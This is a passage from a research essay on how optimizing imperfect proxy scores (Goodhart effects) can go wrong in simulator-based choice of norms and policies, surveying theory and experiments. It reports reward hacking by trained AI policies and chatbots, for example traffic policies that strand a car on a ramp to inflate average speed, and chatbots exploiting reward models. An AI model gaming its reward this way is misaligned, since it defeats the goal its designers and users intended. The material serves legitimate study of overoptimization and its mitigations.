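The middle step holds because N* has the highest score, and the other two hold because no score is off by more than e. The true value of the chosen norm system is therefore within 2e of the best. The loss can be as large as 2e. If e is 0.1, norm systems with true values of 0.7 and 0.9 may both score 0.8, and the designer may pick the worse one.

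Similar reasoning gives a test for harm. If N₀ stands for the existing rules,

T(N*) − T(N₀) ≥ S(N*) − S(N₀) − 2e.

If no score is off by more than e, a change that raises the score by more than 2e is sure to be an improvement. The best tax rules for equality scored 0.61 higher than having no rules, so they could be worse only if at least one of the two scores were off by more than about 0.3.

For the winner to be near the best, the limit e has to hold for both the winner and the truly best rule. Nobody knows in advance which candidates those will be, so in practice it has to hold for all of them. A small average error is not enough. If 49,999 scores are exact and one is too high by 1, the average error is 0.00002, but the overrated rule may well win. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes this point about AI systems trained to maximize a reward. A single bad output with a higher proxy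 reward than the truly best one can be enough to misdirect training. A bad output with a middling reward can also be harmful, because gradual training may stall near it.

Designers usually check a simulator by comparing its output with what happened under the existing rules. This estimates only the error for N₀ in the bound. In the revenue example, that error is zero, while the winner's error is 0.80.

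### Four ways for a measure to come apart from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four effects that can break the link between a measure and a goal once someone optimizes the measure. They often occur together, and some can arise from a faulty simulator as well as a faulty formula.

The regressional effect generalizes the optimizer's curse. If the measure is the goal plus some noise, selecting for the measure also selects for the noise. Suppose a ministry wants rules under which people trust each other, and it picks the rules that did best in a survey about trust. The winning rules probably promote trust, but less than the survey suggests, because the answers also depend on mood and on the wording of the questions. Manheim and Garrabrant say that every inexact measure has this effect. It is the mildest of the four, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests using Bayesian reasoning to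 counter it.

In the extremal effect, optimization pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A town notices that litter decreased as it raised the fine from €20 to €100, and concludes that a €5,000 fine would leave the streets spotless. But at that level, wardens may stop issuing fines and courts may refuse to enforce them. The relationship may have been curved all along, but too slightly to notice at low fines, or it may change abruptly at a certain level, which is hard to anticipate from ordinary data.

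The causal effect occurs when an authority intervenes on something that correlated with the goal but did not cause it. For example, people in places with many clubs may trust each other more because trusting people like to join clubs. A norm that forces everyone to join a club then raises membership without changing trust. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for chatbots, in which good answers tend to be longer but lengthening an answer does not improve it. The intervention can also weaken a relationship that was real. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a plan to build many windmills in a windy place, which overlooks that the windmills will slow the wind.

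The adversarial effect arises only when other people have goals of their own. If a government pays firms for every unemployed person they hire, some firms will dismiss workers in order to rehire them. The usual illustration is a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the British paid for dead cobras and people started breeding live ones. A simulator can reveal this effect only if its agents can look for loopholes. The evaders in the tax model can't, so they won't invent a new trick under any tax schedule, even one that would tempt real people to do so.

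### When further search is useless, and when it does harm

If errors are independent of true value, whether overoptimization merely wastes effort or does harm depends mainly on how common very large errors are.

Suppose that the true values of candidate norms are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one simulator the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.32. In another, 999 scores out of 1,000 are exact, and the remaining one is too high by 10. The spread of the errors is the same in both, and so is the correlation between score and true value, at 0.95. A designer sets a minimum score and adopts a norm at random from those that reach it. The average true value of the adopted norm is then:

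| Minimum score | Normal errors | Rare, very large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

If scoring errors are normally distributed, raising the minimum score a norm must reach always improves the selected norms on average. If errors are occasionally very large, raising the minimum helps only up to a point, beyond which almost all the norms that reach it are mediocre ones with inflated scores. This happens because a true value of 5, for example, is much rarer than an error of 10, so a very high score is much more likely to come from an error.

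Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They assume that errors are independent of true value. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential function as their size grows, and light-tailed otherwise. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, then as the minimum score for selection rises, the average true value of the selected options returns to the average across all options. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without bound.

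Alignment scores lie between −1 and 1, so neither limit applies to them literally. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work comes closer to this case, because they also study goals that lie between 0 and 1. With exponentially distributed errors, the goal rises and then stays level as the measure keeps rising, so the extra search is merely wasted. With power-law errors, which are heavy-tailed, the goal rises and then falls back to where it started.

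They also calculate how selective a designer can safely be. With power-law errors and a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, picking from a group smaller than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Safely picking from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, a correlation of 0.99 remains useful down to roughly the best candidate in 50 billion. The shape of the errors is therefore more important to report than how well the simulator correlates with reality.

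These results change if errors depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which scores are exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for mediocre ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, yet the highest scores all go to mediocre options. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) find that the goal keeps rising with the measure despite this dependence if goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. In one of their examples with heavy-tailed errors, however, large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal, and optimizing the measure drives the goal down to its minimum.

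Search can do harm even without random errors if the measure omits something that competes for the same resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses this situation. Suppose a city divides 100 hours of inspectors' time between tax evasion and restaurant hygiene, and the public benefit is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each. The city's measure counts only tax evasion. With 20 hours on tax evasion and 80 on hygiene, the benefit is 13.4. Moving hours to tax evasion raises the benefit at first, to 14.1 at an even split. But the measure keeps rising until tax evasion gets all 100 hours, when the benefit is only 10. The early gains may encourage the city to continue, and the measure doesn't show where to stop.

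*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much information a designer must specify to make a powerful optimizer safe. The optimizer knows the real environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy that grades outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, it does worse than someone who acts without any information unless the proxy contains at least a/p bits of information about what people want. Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, and a grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal get worse relative to the level that counts as safe. If a is 2.3 and p is one in a million, the designer has to convey at least 2.3 million bits.

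The theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but they still treat the groups as unrelated. This assumption fits an AI system acting freely in the world better than it fits a search over a dozen tax rates and shares. In such a search, similar rules usually have similar effects, and most conceivable disasters can't happen. A search that can write rules in ordinary language is more like the freely acting AI system.

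They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can convey, optimizing some proxy to a limited degree does better than acting without information. The theorem does not specify what that degree is.

### Choosing at random among the better options

A designer could choose a norm at random from the best-scoring tenth instead of taking the one with the highest score. Jessica Taylor proposed this method in 2016 and called it quantilization. The designer starts with a reference policy, here a distribution of norms they have some reason to trust, such as rules that comparable countries have adopted. They rank these norms by score and draw one from the top fraction q, with the same relative probabilities as in the reference policy.

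Drawing a norm at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the reference policy limits expected harm, whatever is wrong with the score. Each norm becomes at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a random draw from that policy. If one reference norm in 1,000 is disastrous and q is one tenth, the chance of adopting a disastrous norm is at most 1 in 100. If a disastrous norm has the highest score, a designer who always picks the highest-scoring norm will adopt it.

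Choosing at random from the top fraction q of norms gives a lower score on average than choosing the best one. If scores are normally distributed, the top tenth of 1,000 norms average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the single best averages about 3.24. If the scores are accurate, the designer therefore gives up almost half of the possible gain over an average norm. A smaller q reduces this loss but gives less protection against overoptimization.

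The guarantee also depends on how safe the reference policy is. If an evolutionary search starts with tax rates drawn evenly between 0% and 100%, many of them will be rates that no country has tried, so sampling from the better candidates would provide little safety. A rule such as a national tax also applies to everyone at once. A 1% chance of disaster may be too high when a country adopts only one tax system, and voters may not accept a random draw as a reason for choosing it.

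A common alternative in AI training is to subtract a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each option has become. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no penalty and no gain in true value. It does this by giving a small probability to options with enormous errors. For example, raising the probability of one overrated norm from one in a million to 1% incurs a penalty of only 0.08. Quantilization with the best tenth has a much larger penalty, 2.3, but would never let that norm's probability exceed one in 100,000.

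### What the theorems leave open

All of these guarantees depend on facts about the errors, and the simulator cannot supply those facts. The 2e bound is useful only to someone who knows e. The results on tails depend on how errors are distributed across candidate norms, and Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that in real settings people can observe neither the goal nor the discrepancy.

Theorems about transfer from simulation to reality face a similar difficulty. In *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) consider a designer who has a set of simulators and chooses the controller with the smallest worst-case shortfall across them. They prove that the controller's shortfall in the real world grows at most roughly with the square root of the task's length times the complexity of the set. But they assume that one of the simulators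 matches the real world exactly, and that the world follows linear equations with normally distributed noise. An engineer who is unsure only about a robot's weight and friction might accept these assumptions as an approximation. A set of simulated economies with different numbers of tax evaders doesn't contain the real economy if people can't work less, emigrate or vote the government out in any of them.

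A designer could widen the set, but no theorem can establish when it is wide enough. Measuring the errors requires cases where someone knows both the score and the true value, including cases far from the rules already in force.

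## Experiments in which both the proxy and the true score are known

Researchers can create cases in which both scores are known by picking one score and treating it as the truth. They run a search that optimizes an imperfect proxy without access to the true score, and record both scores throughout to see when the search starts to overoptimize the proxy. Most of these experiments concern chatbots, but a few simulate traffic and epidemic policy, which are closer to choosing norms.

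### Picking the best of n answers

Chatbot developers often use a reward model, which is a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It gives each answer a score that serves as a proxy for human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI set out to measure how far developers can raise this score before the answers get worse. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. The smaller models provided the proxy scores, and the large model provided the true score.

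The simplest way to optimize a proxy is best-of-n selection. The chatbot writes n answers to a question, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how strongly this changes the chatbot's output, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where Q(x) is the probability of answer x before selection and P(x) its probability afterwards. KL is 0 if selection changes nothing, and it grows as selection favours answers that used to be rare.

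For best-of-n selection, KL depends only on n. Let u be the fraction of the chatbot's answers that score lower than a given answer. All n answers fall below position u with probability uⁿ, so selection makes an answer at position u n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best of n answers, log u averages −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.19 for two answers, 1.4 for ten, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Once n is large, each tenfold increase adds only about 2.3.

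The researchers found that the true score first rises and then falls. If d is the square root of KL, and the chatbot starts with an average true score of 0, these formulas fit the results:

- best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that differ between reward models. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at d = α/β, which is four times the KL of the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best choice is n ≈ 150, and the whole gain disappears only at n ≈ 24 million. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it still held.

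Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot itself in many small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each step builds on the last, so the chatbot can move much further from its starting point than with best-of-n selection. Reinforcement learning also requires more KL than best-of-n to produce both the gain and the later damage, so KL is a poor way to compare search methods. In an evolutionary search for norms, each generation also builds on the one before, so the number of candidates tested may understate how far the search has moved.

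Larger proxies generally led to better true scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than guessing. A larger chatbot gained less from optimization, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL. Normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the eventual fall in the true score, so the proxies must also have made rarer, larger mistakes or systematic ones.

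### How much search the data can support

A proxy trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization, but the 2022 experiments did not yield a simple formula for the relationship. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). They write M for the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K for the largest KL the developer allows.

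They derive the formula from an idealized model, in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true score with standard deviation σ. Each question makes a random share p of all answers suitable. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given question, and they contain no information about any other answer. The best a developer can hope for is to find the best of those 2pM answers, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above their mean. The limit on KL caps the gain separately, at σ√(2K). Together,

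gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons and proxy can come within a constant factor of this ceiling, so the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M. They advise setting K close to log(pM), because a smaller K limits the possible gain and a larger one risks overoptimization.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the true score, and models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They increased M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they tried values of n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true score. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fit was nearly as good for the larger proxies. The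 curve still explained around 95% of the variation when they added noise that reversed a third of the comparisons.

A curve in log M, without the square root, explained 99.0% in the same test, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula. If gains were proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise them by only 40%.

The experiment does not test the advice about K, because Aouad and colleagues used the true score to pick the best n. The advice is also hard to turn into a number. For best-of-n selection, K = log(pM) gives an n of about 2.7pM, or 1,600 answers if M is 600 and every comparison is relevant. But their proof that the gain is achievable covers only values of K up to log(p√(2M)), or about 94 answers under the same assumptions.

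### Data and search effort in the choice of norms

For someone choosing norms, M would be the number of judgements about what people actually care about, such as a panel's judgements of which of two simulated societies is fairer. Extra simulation runs would not count, because they only make the proxy more precise. K would measure how strongly the search has concentrated on norm systems that were rare among its starting candidates. If a program drew 50,000 tax systems at random and kept the best, K would be about 9.8. Aouad and colleagues' advice would then call for at least 18,000 relevant comparisons.

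Montes and Sierra used no comparisons because they wrote their equality score by hand. Taken literally, the formula would then allow no gain, yet their search did make the simulated society more equal. The Gini index already contains knowledge about equality that a reward model would have to learn from examples. However, a handwritten score is not fitted to data, so more data improves it only if somebody uses the data to revise it.

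The idealized model also treats every answer as unrelated to every other. In tax systems with about a dozen numbers, however, a tax rate of 31% has almost the same effects as one of 30%. Judging one norm system therefore gives information about similar ones, so fewer judgements may be enough.

A chatbot also has a natural starting distribution, made up mostly of sensible answers. A search for taxes that starts from random rates has no such distribution, so a small KL from its starting point doesn't show that the result is safe. The general advice to search harder only with more evidence about the true value still makes sense for norms, but we can't use the formula to calculate how much harder.

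### Traffic and epidemics

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied proxies in simulators of road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and a video game. They used reinforcement learning to train policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. Like a norm system with fixed numbers, an epidemic policy imposes rules on a simulated population, but it is more flexible because it can change the restrictions from day to day.

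One study trained neural networks of different sizes on nine proxies, each designed to be wrong in one of three ways. A proxy counted as misaligned if larger networks, which are better at optimizing, got lower true scores.

| Kind of error | Meaning | Example | Misaligned proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right considerations with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
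| Ontological | Different considerations stand in for the same goal | Average speed instead of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | The measure covers only part of the system | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

The researchers chose these proxies themselves, so the counts don't estimate how often real measures fail. The counts also depend on how optimization is increased. A video game proxy that was harmless with larger networks lowered the true score when training went on longer. Still, leaving out a consideration plausibly does more damage than weighting it slightly wrongly. The fairness formula in the tax model, which ignores what happens to honest agents, has an ontological error.

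In one traffic experiment, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the policy controls some of them. The goal is short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disturbance to the other cars. Larger networks stopped a car on the ramp and left it there. The many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the cars stuck on the ramp never arrived. The behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues found abrupt changes like this for four of the five misaligned proxies, so a designer who extrapolates from weaker optimization may get no warning.

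The epidemic simulator represents Covid-19 in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day the policy raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions, on a five-stage scale. The proxy penalizes harm to health and the economy, and the true score also penalizes political damage. Larger networks introduced restrictions earlier, before many people were in intensive care. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it was politically damaging, because people may resent restrictions when they see little illness. A government that cared less about popularity might prefer this policy, so whether the search went wrong depends on the weight someone gave to political damage.

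Pan and colleagues also collected trained policies and labelled each as acceptable or problematic by its true score, leaving out unclear cases. They labelled 32 of the 61 traffic policies and 6 of the 13 epidemic policies as problematic. The proxy and the true score still usually had a strong positive correlation. Of the four simulators, only the traffic one had a negative correlation, when average speed replaced commuting time.

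They then tested detectors, programs that try to spot a bad policy by how much its actions differ from those of a trusted one. On the epidemic task, a detector using one measure of that difference rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88% of the time. With another measure, the figure was 45%, which is worse than guessing. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

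### A correlation that holds only for ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain in *Correlated Proxies* how a proxy can correlate well with the true score and still fail. People choose a proxy because it matches the goal under behaviour they are used to. Average speed is a good sign of short commutes when drivers behave normally, which rarely includes parking on a ramp. Optimization leads to situations that were rare or absent before, where the correlation may not hold.

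They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true score over the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy. Reward hacking, as they define it, occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets a lower true score than the reference policy. This matches the earlier definition of a harmful change, with the reference policy in place of the existing rules.

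For the epidemic, the reference policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used during the pandemic. Under this policy, the proxy that omits political cost correlates with the true score. Optimizing this proxy lowered the true score from −12.26 to −29.57, although a policy trained directly on the true score reached −2.65, so there was a lot of room for improvement. In traffic, optimizing the proxy lowered the true score from −2,280 to −57,380.

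### Penalizing departures from a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues propose to optimize the proxy minus a penalty for leaving familiar territory:

maximize J(π) − λ √χ²(μ, μ_ref), with λ = σ √(1 − r²).

J(π) is the average proxy score of policy π, and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The occupancy μ is the share of time the new policy spends in each situation, and μ_ref is the same for the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the sum of (μ − μ_ref)²/μ_ref over all situations. The penalty should be larger when the correlation is weaker.

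Suppose the reference policy keeps the country in a strict lockdown on 1% of days. A new policy that does so on 10% of days has a χ² of about 0.8, and one that does so on 50% has a χ² of about 24. χ² rises sharply when something very rare becomes common. For the overrated norm that went from one in a million to 1% with almost no KL penalty, χ² is about 100.

The penalty comes from a theorem. If g is the gain in the proxy over the reference policy, in standard deviations, then the gain in the true score, also in standard deviations, is at least

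(1/r) × ( g − √((1 − r²) χ²) ).

With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, the true score improves by at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference. The theorem covers only policies that stay within situations the reference policy sometimes enters.

The table gives median true scores over five training runs, with the χ² penalty applied in different ways. Higher is better.

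| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Optimized for the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Penalty on changed actions | −1.29 | −12.29 |
| Penalty on changed situations | −2.18 | −10.68 |
| Penalty on changed situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 |
| Optimized for the true score | −0.93 | −2.65 |

All three penalties prevented the collapse. In traffic, the best penalty achieved 84% of the possible improvement over the reference policy. In the epidemic, the best χ² penalty achieved only 16%, and the penalty on actions achieved none. Small changes in daily decisions can add up to a very different epidemic, so a policy may stay close to the reference in its actions and still end up in unfamiliar situations. Chatbot developers usually penalize changes in actions, but the two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives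 a single answer to each question.

These results are somewhat better than a real designer could expect, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true score. For the epidemic, the χ² penalty on situations beat the reference policy at six of the seven strengths they tried. A KL penalty on situations beat it at only seven of fourteen, and did far worse than it at the weaker strengths. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that a KL penalty on a chatbot's answers brought no more benefit than stopping training early.

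### Preparing for the worst true score

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but consider every true score that has correlation r with the proxy. They look for the policy with the best worst-case performance across these scores, an approach called max-min.

The minimum has an exact formula. If the scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the worst case for a policy is

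r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

The first term is the part of the true score that moves with the proxy. The rest of the true score could be anything, and in the worst case it is low in exactly the situations that the new policy makes more common. Subtracting g² leaves out the part of the change that the proxy already measures. With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, this bound guarantees a gain of 0.8, compared with 0.5 from Laidlaw and colleagues' bound.

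Liu and colleagues trained new policies in the same simulators. In the epidemic simulator, the reference policy had a true score of −12.01. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty method scored −12.84 in these runs, slightly worse than the reference, and −11.06 when the program estimated the occupancies more carefully. The max-min policy scored −11.01, so most of its advantage over the original penalty method came from better estimation. In traffic, the original penalty method had a better true score than max-min. The max-min policies, which were trained for the worst case, did much better in the worst case.

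Even so, their worst cases were −63 for the epidemic and −268 for traffic. The unchanged reference policy has a worst case of 0 by the same formula, because g and χ² are both 0, so the training did not find the best policy by its own criterion. This is probably because the program has to estimate from samples how much more common rare situations have become, and a few large ratios can dominate χ².

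A second version of the method assumes that the true score is a weighted sum of known features. This rules out many far-fetched true scores, and it produced the best epidemic policy, with a true score of −9.90. But its guarantee covers only true scores built from the features the designer lists. The policy's worst case was a gain of 0.65 if the true score could contain only the features in the proxy, but a loss of 0.17 if it could also include political cost. Allowing features outside the proxy had the same effect in traffic, where a guaranteed gain of 0.20 became a possible loss of 0.12.

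Both versions also need a value for r, which the designer has to guess. The table gives the true scores of max-min policies trained with different guesses. The traffic scores are on a different scale from those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

| Assumed correlation r | Epidemic | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −18.48 | −1,428 |
| 0.3 | −19.27 | −750 |
| 0.5 | −13.75 | −1,034 |
| 0.7 | −11.01 | −1,399 |
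| 0.9 | −11.05 | −1,337 |
| Reference policy | −12.01 | −1,004 |

In the epidemic simulator, every guess for r that Liu and colleagues tried up to 0.6 produced a policy worse than the reference, even though a low guess should in theory make the method more cautious. In the traffic simulator, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy better than the reference. Liu and colleagues chose the r with the best worst-case result, without using the true score, and this happened to select good values in both simulators. They acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose r.

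One of their suggestions is to estimate r from a sample of cases where both scores are known, and to use the lower end of the confidence interval. If 50 independent cases show a correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.82. In the epidemic simulator, guesses around the cautious, lower end of that interval led to worse outcomes than the reference policy, while guesses around the middle led to better ones.

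### The advantage of existing rules

A penalty for deviating from the reference policy favors existing practice, whether or not that practice is good. In the epidemic simulator, the reference policy partly copies what governments did, and the penalized policies had true scores closer to the reference policy's than to the best available score. If governments had reacted too slowly, the penalty would have counted against a policy that reacted much faster.

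For norms, the penalty can rule out a reform. The French labour policy that De Bufala and Kant found would abolish fixed-term contracts. If every norm system in the reference distribution allows such contracts, the guarantee cannot cover abolishing them, however beneficial that might be. The same was true of every institution before it was first tried.

A single tax code is not a distribution either, and every other code would be infinitely far from it. A designer could use the tax systems of comparable countries instead, but the choice of countries would then affect which reforms look risky. Including only low-tax countries penalizes proposals for high taxes, and including only high-tax countries penalizes proposals for low ones. The choice of countries is therefore political, although it appears in the method as a technical setting.

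### The true score is also a model

In all these experiments, the researchers chose what to count as the true score. The large reward models are themselves imperfect proxies for human judgement. Laidlaw and colleagues used a reward model with 8 billion parameters to supply the true score in a chatbot experiment. They did not train a chatbot directly on it because they had found that enough optimization could exploit that model too.

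The true score for the epidemic is a formula with hand-chosen weights. Liu and colleagues list these as 10 each for infections and political cost, 0.1 for the level of restrictions and 0.01 for smooth changes. Other weights would change how much harm the search appears to have done.

Two groups of researchers chose opposite true scores in the blood sugar simulator. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true score. Larger networks reduced the risk but gave more insulin, which cost more than the avoided emergency visits would have. Laidlaw and colleagues used the patient's health as the true score and a measure that prioritizes the cost of insulin as the proxy, so a policy that protects the patient at great expense succeeds in their experiment but fails in the one by Pan and colleagues.

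In the traffic and epidemic experiments, the proxy and the true score are computed from the same simulated world, so the gap between them comes entirely from the proxy measure and none of it from simulator error. If real people ignored restrictions that the simulated population obeys, both scores would be wrong in the same runs, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

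## Decision rules judged by the model that produced them

Researchers outside social simulation also often judge a decision rule by the model that produced it, or by a very similar one. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) call this model-based evaluation in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, and show that it can yield a large estimated gain for a rule that achieves nothing.

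### A survey of one journal

To find out how common the practice is, Bastani and colleagues ran a keyword search of *Management Science*, a leading journal for quantitative research on decisions, and found 875 papers from 2015 to 2024. A language model picked out 111 based on their titles and abstracts, and the researchers read those in full. They kept 55 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimize a decision such as a price or a delivery route, and reported an improvement.

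Of these 55 papers, 53 judged the new rule with the same kind of model that had produced it, and 35 used exactly the same model. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of those intervals accounted for the search. Many papers didn't defend the method. Those that did usually pointed out that the model predicted accurately (25 papers) or that it gave similar results when refitted to parts of the data (19 papers). Four papers trained a separate model on held-out data to evaluate the rule.

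The survey doesn't show how much any of the 53 improvements was inflated, because nobody knows what the rules would really have achieved. Bastani and colleagues therefore constructed cases where the rules' true performance is known.

### A model that fits and a rule that fails

Suppose a treatment, such as a drug, can be given at any dose from 0 to 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 without treatment to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at the full dose. The past data cover all doses evenly and contain no noise. A researcher fits a straight line through the origin by least squares and gets a slope of (1 + 0.99)/2 = 0.995.

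This line explains 96% of the variation in outcomes, and for doses up to 0.99 it is never off by more than 0.015. But because it always slopes upwards, the optimizer picks a dose of 1. At that dose it predicts an outcome of 0.995, close to the best possible, but the real outcome is 0.

The usual checks don't catch this:

- Accuracy is an average over the past data, and the large errors occur in only 1% of the data.
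- Stability doesn't help because a line fitted to another sample has the same slope and the same error.
- Random assignment ensures that nothing else influenced both the dose and the outcome. In this example nothing did, and the line is still wrong near the full dose.
- Sample splitting, as in cross-fitting, evaluates the dose with a line fitted to separate data. That line also predicts 0.995, because splitting removes only the effect of luck, and luck played no part here.

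With one variable, an analyst would see the problem by looking at the few cases with a dose close to 1. Dozens of variables produce too many rare combinations to inspect, and an optimizer can find the ones where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

A more flexible model could fit the sudden drop. But flexible models need regularization, which pulls their estimates towards simple patterns to keep them from fitting noise. Bastani and colleagues' other example shows that regularization can also create a false gain, even if the model has the right form.

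In this example, refugees can go to town A or town B. Each refugee has one characteristic x, which averages zero, and the outcome equals x in both towns, so it makes no difference where anyone goes. Almost all past refugees went to B. The model has one coefficient for the effect of x in both towns and another for any extra effect in B. The data show clearly that the two coefficients add up to 1, but include too few people in A to estimate each one separately. Ridge regression, a common form of regularization, sets each to 1/2, so the model predicts x in B and x/2 in A.

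For a refugee with x = −1, the model predicts −1 in town B and −0.5 in town A, so the optimizer sends everyone with a negative x to town A. If x follows a standard normal distribution, the predicted average outcome is 1/(2√(2π)), or about 0.20, while the real average is still 0. A model trained on separate data splits the coefficients in the same way, so it predicts the same false gain. If the share of refugees in town A were fixed, enough data would correct the estimates. In the proof, that share shrinks as the data grow, so the false gain persists even as the model's average error shrinks to zero.

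### Refugees for whom no placement helps

Bastani and colleagues then tested the method on a realistic problem, refugee resettlement. Resettlement agencies in the United States decide where to send refugees who have no ties in the country. In 2018 the Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, proposed predicting each refugee's chance of finding a job in each place, then assigning refugees so that as many as possible are expected to find jobs without exceeding any place's capacity.

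The Immigration Policy Lab (2019) compared its evaluation to backtesting an investment strategy on historical data. For Switzerland, it reported that the algorithm would have raised employment among asylum seekers from 15% to 26%. But unlike the return on an unbought share, whether a refugee would have found a job in a different city can't be looked up, so the evaluation had to use the predictive model's estimate. Published gains from the lab and another team that used model-based evaluation range from 22% to 75%.

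Bastani and colleagues generated artificial refugees with the same mix of ages, education and countries of origin as in the American data, and assigned them at random to 43 places. The probability that a refugee finds a job was

½ × (refugee's effect) + ½ × (place's effect).

No placement can raise total employment under this formula as long as every place is full. Suppose two refugees have effects of 0.6 and 0.2, and two places with room for one refugee each have effects of 0.4 and 0.2. Sending the stronger refugee to the better place gives employment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The opposite placement gives 0.4 and 0.3. The expected number of jobs is 0.7 either way.

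The researchers trained models on 33,000 of these refugees, used them to place 1,000 new ones, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. With the method from the 2018 proposal, which fits a separate set of boosted decision trees for each place, the estimated gain was around 60%. Two other kinds of model produced smaller false gains. Bastani and colleagues warn against concluding that those models are safer, because the ranking of the models changed under other simulation settings.

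They also evaluated each placement with models refitted to resampled training data, as the other refugee-matching team had done. This reduced the false gain for the boosted trees but left much of it. For a regularized linear model, the resampled evaluations were at least as inflated as the original one.

### Checking the published gains

The false gain of 60% shows that the evaluation method can produce an estimated gain of the published size when there is none. It does not show that refugee matching fails, and Bastani and colleagues say the published placement rules may still work. They sent their critique to both teams before posting their paper. The lab's researchers responded with new estimates in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026).

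Their main tool was inverse probability weighting (IPW), which needs no predictions. It uses only the refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them:

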